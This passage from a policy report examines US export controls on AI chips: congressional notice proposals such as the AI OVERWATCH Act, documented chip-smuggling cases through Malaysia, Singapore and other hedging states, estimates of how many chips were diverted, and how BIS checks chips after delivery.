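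But the study was right about the direction of the market. By 1999 ordinary desktop computers were passing 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple advertised its new Power Mac as so fast that the government restricted its export. Clinton raised the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS that summer, but the 180-day wait delayed the change until January 2000. He announced the next increase weeks later. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, and by early 2002 President Bush had raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original level.

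Congress relaxed the law because its speed threshold was out of date, not because it had rejected advance notice. A threshold for AI chips could also become outdated, since Nvidia's B200 already has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200. But the United States now wants to restrict whichever chips are most powerful at the time, so Congress may be willing to leave a threshold in place for longer.

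### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in December 2025, the month the administration said it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The bill would require a license for AI chips going to any company that is located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The original version listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". US forces captured Maduro about two weeks after the bill was introduced. Newer versions replace Venezuela with any other arms-embargoed country that the Secretary of State designates.

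At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send a copy of the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The copy would show the number of chips, the end user and the license conditions. BIS would also have to certify that:

- enforceable mechanisms ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly
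- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers
- the sale will not reduce the US lead in total computing power over the country concerned

The first certification would be very hard to give honestly for a large Chinese technology company. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced in April, would make it even harder by requiring BIS to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" any such support. BIS could hardly do this for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. If officials took the wording seriously, the certifications would stop more sales than votes in Congress would. Otherwise, members of Congress could protest, but a court would probably not intervene, because the 2018 Act shields most licensing decisions from judicial review.

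The House bill follows section 36 closely on how Congress can block a license. BIS could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. The resolution would get the same fast track in the Senate as one against an arms sale. If the Senate committee does nothing for ten days, a supporter can move to bring the resolution to the floor, where the rules limit debate and a simple majority decides. In the House, the fast track would start only after the committee had approved the resolution, so the committee's chair could still block it by not acting on it.

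Thirty days gives Congress little time to stop a sale. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution, which leaves Congress less than three weeks to pass it and only a few days to override a veto.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. According to Khawam, the amended bill lengthened the notice to 60 days in the summer, when Congress is often away. It also added a second category of chips that BIS could not license for these countries. The April and June texts put a chip in this category if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 falls outside the category because its TPP is 15,832 and its performance density is 19.4, just under the density limit. The B200 falls inside it because its TPP is well over 21,000.

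The ban also covers any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 whose computing power meets the ordinary thresholds. Nvidia therefore could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip just below the H200's level, as it designed the H20 to fit just below the limits in the 2023 rule. The H20 would probably need a license. Its TPP is too low to require one, but the bill also covers chips that read memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20 reads at about 4,000.

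The power to block individual licenses has changed from one version to the next:

| Version | Notice before a license | Joint resolution | Most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes, with a fast track | Same treatment as other covered chips |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, 60 in summer | No clause | Banned |
| Mast's defense bill amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, 60 in summer | Yes, without a fast track | Banned |

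Mast's amendment is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Without a fast track, the leaders of each house decide whether a resolution gets a vote, and in the Senate it normally needs 60 votes to end debate. The longer summer notice would also help less than it seems to, because BIS would have to wait 60 days but only resolutions enacted in the first 30 would count.

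David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. The constitutional objection looks weak because Article I gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. A joint resolution also meets the conditions the Supreme Court set in *Chadha*.

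### What the bill would mean for a Gulf or Malaysian buyer

Under the April and June versions, four buyers outside China would fare as follows:

| Buyer | Would Congress get notice? | Would the sale need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | No | Yes, as now |
| A locally owned data center in Malaysia | No | Yes, as now |
| A Malaysian subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen | Yes, for H200 chips | Yes, and BIS would have to refuse Blackwell chips |
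| A "trusted" American cloud company in Saudi Arabia | No | No |

The bill mostly covers Chinese buyers, wherever they are, so a Chinese company could not avoid the notice to Congress by ordering through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. But Humain could order 100,000 chips without any notice, and so could a Malaysian company with a large minority shareholder in Shanghai, as long as its ultimate parent was not Chinese.

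The last row comes from a separate part of the bill, under which BIS would designate some American companies as trusted. These companies could send chips to countries outside the restricted group without the licenses required by the two main sections of the EAR on AI chips. They would have to own and control the chips once they were running, meet security standards, pass yearly audits and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could not hold more than 10% of a trusted company.

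The change would be largest in Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft and Amazon now need licenses for their own data centers. In Malaysia, American companies are already exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The bill relies on yearly audits instead, so BIS could know less about these shipments unless it required monthly reports in the new program.

The 10% limit doesn't apply to Gulf investors, so an Emirati fund could own a large part of a trusted company. This matters because G42 is considering becoming an American company. But G42 would probably fail another condition, because it plans to put most of its computing power in Abu Dhabi and would need at least as much in the United States to qualify.

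Supporters expect the exemption to help American cloud companies build in friendly countries before Chinese competitors do. It would also let them serve a Saudi bank or ministry from a data center they control, which seems safer than selling the chips to a local owner. But it would remove the government's review of large shipments to hedging states in the same bill that adds congressional review of exports to China.

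### Into the defense bill

Most bills that a committee approves never become law, so supporters tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The same approach had failed in 2025. The Senate's defense bill that year included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators dropped that provision after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

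In July 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee put the AI OVERWATCH Act into a large package of amendments to the new defense bill. They also included the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The package got no further for months. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own defense bill by 219 to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version had no comparable chip provisions.

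Two events in the fall strengthened the supporters' position. In the November elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also briefly lost his job after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling chips. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The White House began negotiating the details. It added language on Chinese use of overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

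On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree to include all three bills in the final defense package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills had changed little and had passed the stage when the White House or other parts of the administration typically lobby for final changes. A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects Trump to sign the package because he wants the defense money.

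By December 4 the negotiators had not released the final text, and accounts of it differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Both could be right, because the April bill set no end date for the ban but let BIS change which chips it covered after 24 months. The negotiators may have shortened that period.

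It is also unclear whether Congress will get a vote on individual licenses. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) listed the provisions of the version of the act in the Senate package. BIS would certify to Congress that a sale would not, among other things, hurt American supply or give unauthorized parties remote access. The list does not include a power to block a license. If the final text follows the list, Congress will have kept the notice requirement from the arms-sale model but dropped its most distinctive part, the power to block a sale.

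With a fast track, the new Democratic majorities could at least force votes starting in January. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a resolution without any Republican votes. To override a veto, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Other parliaments

Legislatures in other supplier states have even less say before a sale. The British government decides on export licenses under the Export Control Act 2002 and publishes figures on them every quarter. A parliamentary committee examines the decisions afterward. Committees have asked to review sensitive cases in advance, but governments have refused.

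The Dutch government informs parliament of certain large arms licenses within two weeks of granting them. Dual-use goods get less attention, although the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the government left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports. Including them could have revealed a single company's business.

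Sweden consults members of parliament before deciding on a sale. Its export control agency takes important cases to a council with representatives of the parties in parliament, who give confidential advice that the agency doesn't have to follow. This resembles the American system of informal notice, but the Swedish council is permanent, so its members don't have to threaten a public fight to be heard. Confidential consultation can lead an agency to change or drop a sale, but voters learn very little from it.

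### Whether notice is worth the delay

The best reason for advance notice of sales to hedging states is that someone outside the administration would see the terms. With advance notice, committee members could have asked in November 2025 what security requirements G42 and Humain had to meet and who would check them. The Commerce Department has never published those requirements. Members could also have asked whether the sheikh who chairs G42 had business with the president's family. An independent review of the license would have made the White House's denial of any conflict of interest easier to believe.

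Notifying Congress can also help American negotiators. An official who wants stricter terms from Abu Dhabi can say that Congress won't accept anything weaker, and the buyer has some reason to believe it. Congress has never blocked a sale, but Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from one in 1986, which suggests that the tactic works anyway. It would work less well if buyers concluded that the president would always win the vote.

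Delay is the most common objection. BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in 2023, so another 30 days would nearly double the wait. That would be a burden for a small order, but the first chips for G42 arrived about six months after their approval, and committees could have done their review in that time. The arms-sale law deals with small orders by setting a minimum value. Its lowest threshold is $14 million, or about 400 H200s at roughly $35,000 each. A rack of 32 would need no notice, while an order for 35,000 Blackwell chips would far exceed the threshold. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no minimum, so a single H200 for a university in Beijing would require the same certifications as 150,000 for Tencent.

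Leaks are a more serious problem. A license application can show competitors how fast a company plans to expand and foreign spies where the chips will be. Mast's June amendment addresses this risk by limiting the licensing information in a resolution to the number and type of chips and the buyer's name. Mast later released the records on China, which helped the public but will not reassure a Saudi company that its information will stay confidential.

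Legislators can also oppose a chip sale for reasons unrelated to chips. Many members of Congress accuse the UAE of arming a militia in Sudan's civil war. An Emirati company could remove every Huawei server from its data centers and still lose its chips over Sudan. Some voters would consider this a good reason to refuse, but refusing would weaken the incentive to keep promises about chips and confirm a hedging government's suspicion that American supply is unreliable. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that industry groups raised a similar worry about the Chip Security Act, arguing that even an impression of growing US government control makes buyers trust American technology less.

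A notice requirement seems less likely than a ban to drive buyers to Huawei. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the strongest argument against the bills is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. A 30-day wait for large Gulf orders would not shut Nvidia out of any market, and buyers there already accept the same wait for American weapons.

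A notice requirement for Gulf sales would also need to cover rule changes that remove the need for a license. If Congress required notice only before BIS issued a license, it would not be told about G42's current purchases, because G42 has not needed a license since BIS changed the rules in July 2026. The 1997 law would have covered a change like this, since it required the president to report to Congress 120 days before moving a country out of tier 3. A similar provision today could require notice before BIS moves a country to a more favorable group or adds a company to an approved list.

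## How chips are diverted, and how many

Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China since the United States began restricting their export, many through countries that could buy the chips without a license. Two large cases, neither of which has gone to trial, account for most of the chips that investigators and journalists have traced, and researchers have to guess how many more went unnoticed. Evidence of smuggling is strong for Malaysia and Singapore and very thin for Brazil and the Gulf.

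### The main routes

Diverted AI chips nearly always end up in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chinese law does not forbid selling them there, and resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. The known schemes use four routes, often in combination:

- **False end users.** A buyer tells the supplier that it will use the servers itself, or names an acceptable customer, when the real customer is in China.
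- **Resale through intermediaries.** The servers pass through several dealers, and one of them sells to a Chinese buyer. The original seller may know only the first dealer.
- **Transshipment.** The servers go to a country where the sale looks lawful, and someone sends them on.
- **Transfer after lawful delivery.** A company takes delivery of chips it was entitled to buy, then moves some of them to China.

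Diversion after delivery is the hardest kind to prevent with a license, because the buyer may have been truthful at the time of sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two kinds of business that smugglers use. Shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. Real cloud companies, set up as fronts, buy much larger quantities directly from manufacturers and send some of the chips to China. A cloud company with working data centers is far more likely than a shell company to pass a background check.

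Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centers abroad. This was generally lawful until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates below exclude it.

### Four large cases

None of the four largest cases involving hedging states has gone to trial yet. An indictment is an accusation, and a guilty plea settles only what that defendant did, so any other defendants can still contest the charges.

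| Case | Countries on the route | Value of the goods | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (US) | An unnamed Southeast Asian country, reportedly Thailand | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Hao Global (US) | Singapore and Malaysia | $160 million exported or attempted, about $50 million delivered | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
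| Greg Lui (US) | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Charged |
| Aperia (Singapore) | Singapore and Malaysia | About $390 million | Five people and six companies charged |

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Fortune (2026) noted that nobody had accused the company itself of wrongdoing.

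The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that a Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often mistake this figure for the value of the servers smuggled. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total smuggled is probably well above $510 million, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up in China.

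Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. He allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the intermediary was a Thai company and the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

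The Hao Global case is smaller but more certain. It was part of Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-led investigation. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of the chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Two other men charged in the operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. The Wire China reports that the department announced the case on the same day the administration said it would allow H200 sales to China.

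In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering over alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who says Lui sold to the Chinese government. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes one of the alleged shipments, in which 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China.

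Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have brought the Aperia case as a fraud against the suppliers. They allege that executives of the Aperia Group, a cloud computing business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Fortune (2025) put the transactions at around $390 million. The first three defendants appeared in court in February 2025, and prosecutors have since added more. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the group's companies are contesting the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

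The latest defendant, charged in November 2026, was a director of one of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia for a little over $100 million. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim all of these servers contained Nvidia chips. The average price was about $110,000 per server, compared with about $280,000 in Lui's Kuala Lumpur shipment, so many of Aperia's servers probably held fewer or weaker chips.

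Singapore has said the servers went on to Malaysia, but the charges do not depend on where they went after that. The best public evidence of a link to China comes from Bloomberg, which matched serial numbers and reported that 22 Dell servers sold to Aperia had ended up with a company in Shanghai. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* adds that Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion.

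Few cases have led to a sentence, and the sentences can be short. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced one defendant to a year and a day in June 2026. Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. In August 2026 it charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over server exports to China, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026).

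### Megaspeed and Nvidia's account of smuggling

The most important suspected case of chips being transferred after delivery involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The New York Times reported that a Commerce Department official who visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes.

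In November 2026 The Information made a much larger allegation, that a network around Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang had moved at least 240,000 chips, worth about $7.5 billion, to China. Reuters could not verify this. Based on the breakdown in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*, the total seems to include all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports, another $2 billion routed through a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix, and purchases by a Shanghai company. If Nvidia really found 86,000 of Megaspeed's processors in place, Megaspeed's imports cannot all have been in China at the time. The Information also described Chinese customers renting computing power in Southeast Asia, so the figure may include chips that never entered China.

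Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024, and on November 23, 2026, BIS put it on the Entity List with six related firms. One of the six was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its listing "erroneous", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

Nvidia long denied seeing evidence of diversion, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia that same month for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. Nvidia's public denials continued in November 2025, when a spokesman told reporters that smuggling enough chips for a data center was "extremely difficult and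 risky", according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Nvidia also told The Information that such claims were "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer on December 3, 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly diverted anything. He blamed a complicated supply chain, saying the chips leaked "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that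 its general counsel had stopped sales after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. He said he first suspected diversion "around 2025" (IBTimes UK, *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*).

His explanation fits a case like Hao Global, in which Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, but it fits Megaspeed poorly, because Megaspeed reportedly bought directly from Nvidia and was one of its official cloud partners. It is also hard to reconcile with the spokesman's assurance a year earlier that Nvidia's export control system tracked all transactions, including secondhand sales of older chips. Representative Brian Mast gave a blunter explanation after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, saying in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) that the company probably had the controls of a video game chip company.

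Huang gave no number, so his testimony does little to show how many chips leaked.

### Estimating the total

Three research groups have published estimates of how many chips are diverted. Since newer chips are more powerful, two also convert their totals into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100 equivalents (90% range) |
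|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These are the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its results with the other two. The CNAS study itself rounds its median to 140,000 chips and gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

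All of these estimates come from simulations. The researchers choose a plausible range for each quantity they do not know, such as the number of dealers in China. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals becomes the estimate's range, so the estimate depends on the ranges the researchers chose.

CNAS started from reports in six news outlets, several of which described single orders worth more than $100 million. It simulated the two kinds of smuggling business, shell companies and cloud company fronts, using assumptions about how many there were and how much they ordered. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called this data patchy and likely unreliable, and different sellers may well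 have advertised the same chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimated the total in two ways and combined the results, giving more weight to the first.

Epoch added up the publicly alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public, which it estimates at between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Its median estimate of the total smuggled was 530,000 H100 equivalents.

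Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators and journalists find. Suppose, for illustration, that the reductions leave 150,000 H100 equivalents. If they find 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they find 25%, it is 600,000, and if they find 10%, it is 1.5 million. These totals span almost all of Epoch's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch chose its median partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are about 25% and 33%. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

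Epoch estimated the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who used no dealer. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The two low figures multiply to about 8,000 chips and the two high ones to 1.8 million. The simulation seldom draws both extremes at once, but the range is still very wide. The median for the two years was 700,000 H100 equivalents.

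The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring. The agreement among the three groups is less reassuring because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates partly share the error.

Epoch's list of cases also depends heavily on two entries. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 252,000 of its 282,000 H100 equivalents, and no court has fully tested either allegation. Smaller cases hardly change the total. The Lui charges, for example, came five months after Epoch published. If his servers each held eight chips and were priced like those in the Kuala Lumpur shipment, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, or 3% of the list's total. Another scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one would change the total far more.

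Even the lower estimates of smuggling are large enough to matter. CNAS calculated that smuggled chips provided about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024. Epoch's median estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Its estimate of smuggling would be only about 16% of that total, partly because the total includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

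### Why more cases may not mean more smuggling

The number of seizures and prosecutions depends on both how many chips smugglers move and how hard officials look for them. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship powerful American AI chips. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport then seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more, worth about $12 million, in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officers would have had much less reason to stop the same servers before the permit rule, so the seizures show that smugglers still use the airport but not whether smuggling has grown.

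Detected smuggling attempts account for very little of the smuggling trade. Malaysian customs has linked one syndicate to five attempts worth just over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Trade records suggest a flow more than a hundred times as large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison of customs data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smugglers have to hide shipments from Malaysian and American officials but can declare them fairly openly on arrival in China, which would explain the gap. Some of the gap could also come from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit, and not every server contains controlled chips.

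The record also depends on luck and lags behind the smuggling. The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Lui was charged two or three years after the alleged shipments, so a route that smugglers adopted in 2026 may not show up in court until 2028 or later. BIS also has few investigators. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling deals came to about $140 million, against an annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

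Hedging states have an incentive not to investigate chip diversion, because investigations make it visible. Singapore looks bad partly because its police investigated 22 people and companies and charged some of them. A government that never inspected shipments would have a cleaner record. BIS reduces this incentive a little by considering a country's cooperation when it reviews license applications, but cooperation did not keep Singapore off the November list.

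### Does the evidence support the November list?

BIS said that it added a license requirement for five countries because of their diversion risk. The public evidence for each is very different:

| Country | Court cases and seizures | Other public evidence | Support for the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | On the route in three of the four large cases; 102 servers seized in 2026 | Gap of $3.2 billion in trade records; Megaspeed's data centers | Strong |
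| Singapore | Five people and six companies charged; on the route in two US cases | Headquarters of Megaspeed | Strong |
| Thailand | Reported base of the buyer in the Super Micro case | Companies there among BIS's November additions to the Entity List | Moderate |
| Indonesia | None in the large cases | Unusually high chip imports | Weak |
| Brazil | None in the large cases | None on smuggling | Very weak |

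A common argument against Singapore, based on its share of Nvidia's billings, is misleading because multinational companies often pay through Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. Nvidia's accounts for one quarter showed 22% of its billings going to this country of six million people, but a minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. The better argument is that companies based in Singapore keep appearing in smuggling investigations. That matters even if the chips never land there, though a license requirement tied to the destination does not cover a Singapore company that has its servers delivered to India.

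The evidence on Thailand depends heavily on a press report about one buyer. If the report is right, that buyer may have handled more chips than all the dealers in the smaller cases combined.

Indonesia's high imports are weak evidence of smuggling, because data centers that serve Chinese customers could also explain them. Brazil is harder to explain. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, or may have wanted to act before smugglers moved there. Acting early would be sensible, but the same reasoning would apply to many other countries.

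India is an obvious comparison because exports there need no license. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 400 H100s. Some may have been legitimate. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that companies have a legitimate reason to send chips to Vietnam, which has chip testing plants. The Indian government has confirmed no large smuggling case. The documented volume is small enough that leaving India off the list is defensible, but the public record contains more evidence of physical diversion through India than through Brazil.

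There is very little evidence of chips being diverted through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Neither country appears as a route in any case on Epoch's list. In January 2025 Reuters quoted one unnamed source who said organized smuggling had been tracked out of the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, but no public case involving the UAE has followed. The reported transfer from G42 to Huawei in 2022 involved technology rather than chips, and it came before BIS required licenses to export AI chips to the Gulf.

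The two countries' record looks good, but there has been less opportunity for diversion there, because sales have needed a license since 2023 and G42 received its first chips under the new approvals only in May 2026. The license requirement may have prevented diversion, or smugglers may have preferred countries closer to China. The planned Gulf data centers also differ from the businesses in most of the smuggling cases because they are few, very large and closely watched. However, a site with hundreds of thousands of chips could lose a few thousand without an obvious drop in output.

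## Checking where chips are after delivery

BIS officials can visit foreign data centers to check on chips, but they check only a tiny share of exports and need the host country's permission. Nvidia has software that can estimate which country some of its chips are running in, and Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move American AI chips out of the country, although its trade minister admits that officials don't know who is importing the chips.

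### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official finds out before the sale whether the buyer is real and reliable. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the department's inspector general, describes the procedure after delivery. Analysts in the United States go through shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer, a BIS official based at a US embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer. The analyst proposes one of three ratings for a supervisor to approve:

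| Rating | What the officer found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is complying with the license and the regulations | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | The goods are missing, or the buyer is misusing them | A preliminary investigation and a place on a watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the company would not cooperate | A place on the watch list |

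American officials have no police powers abroad, so they can check chips only if the buyer lets them in and the host government allows the visit. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges visits and sends its own people along. BIS can't compel a government to cooperate, but it can restrict exports to the country's companies if the government refuses. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which rules out license exceptions. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List.

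BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, when BIS could still have refused the sale. The total covers everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

Export control officers made about 88% of the checks, or about 1,620. BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that number held all year, each officer averaged about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. That pace leaves time to look at a few serial numbers but hardly enough to audit a data center.

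The number of overseas posts has since grown to 25. In July, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to fund an increase to 65 and argued that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to watch for diversion. The officer can still visit G42, but since July 2026 there has been no licensed quantity to compare with the number of new chips.

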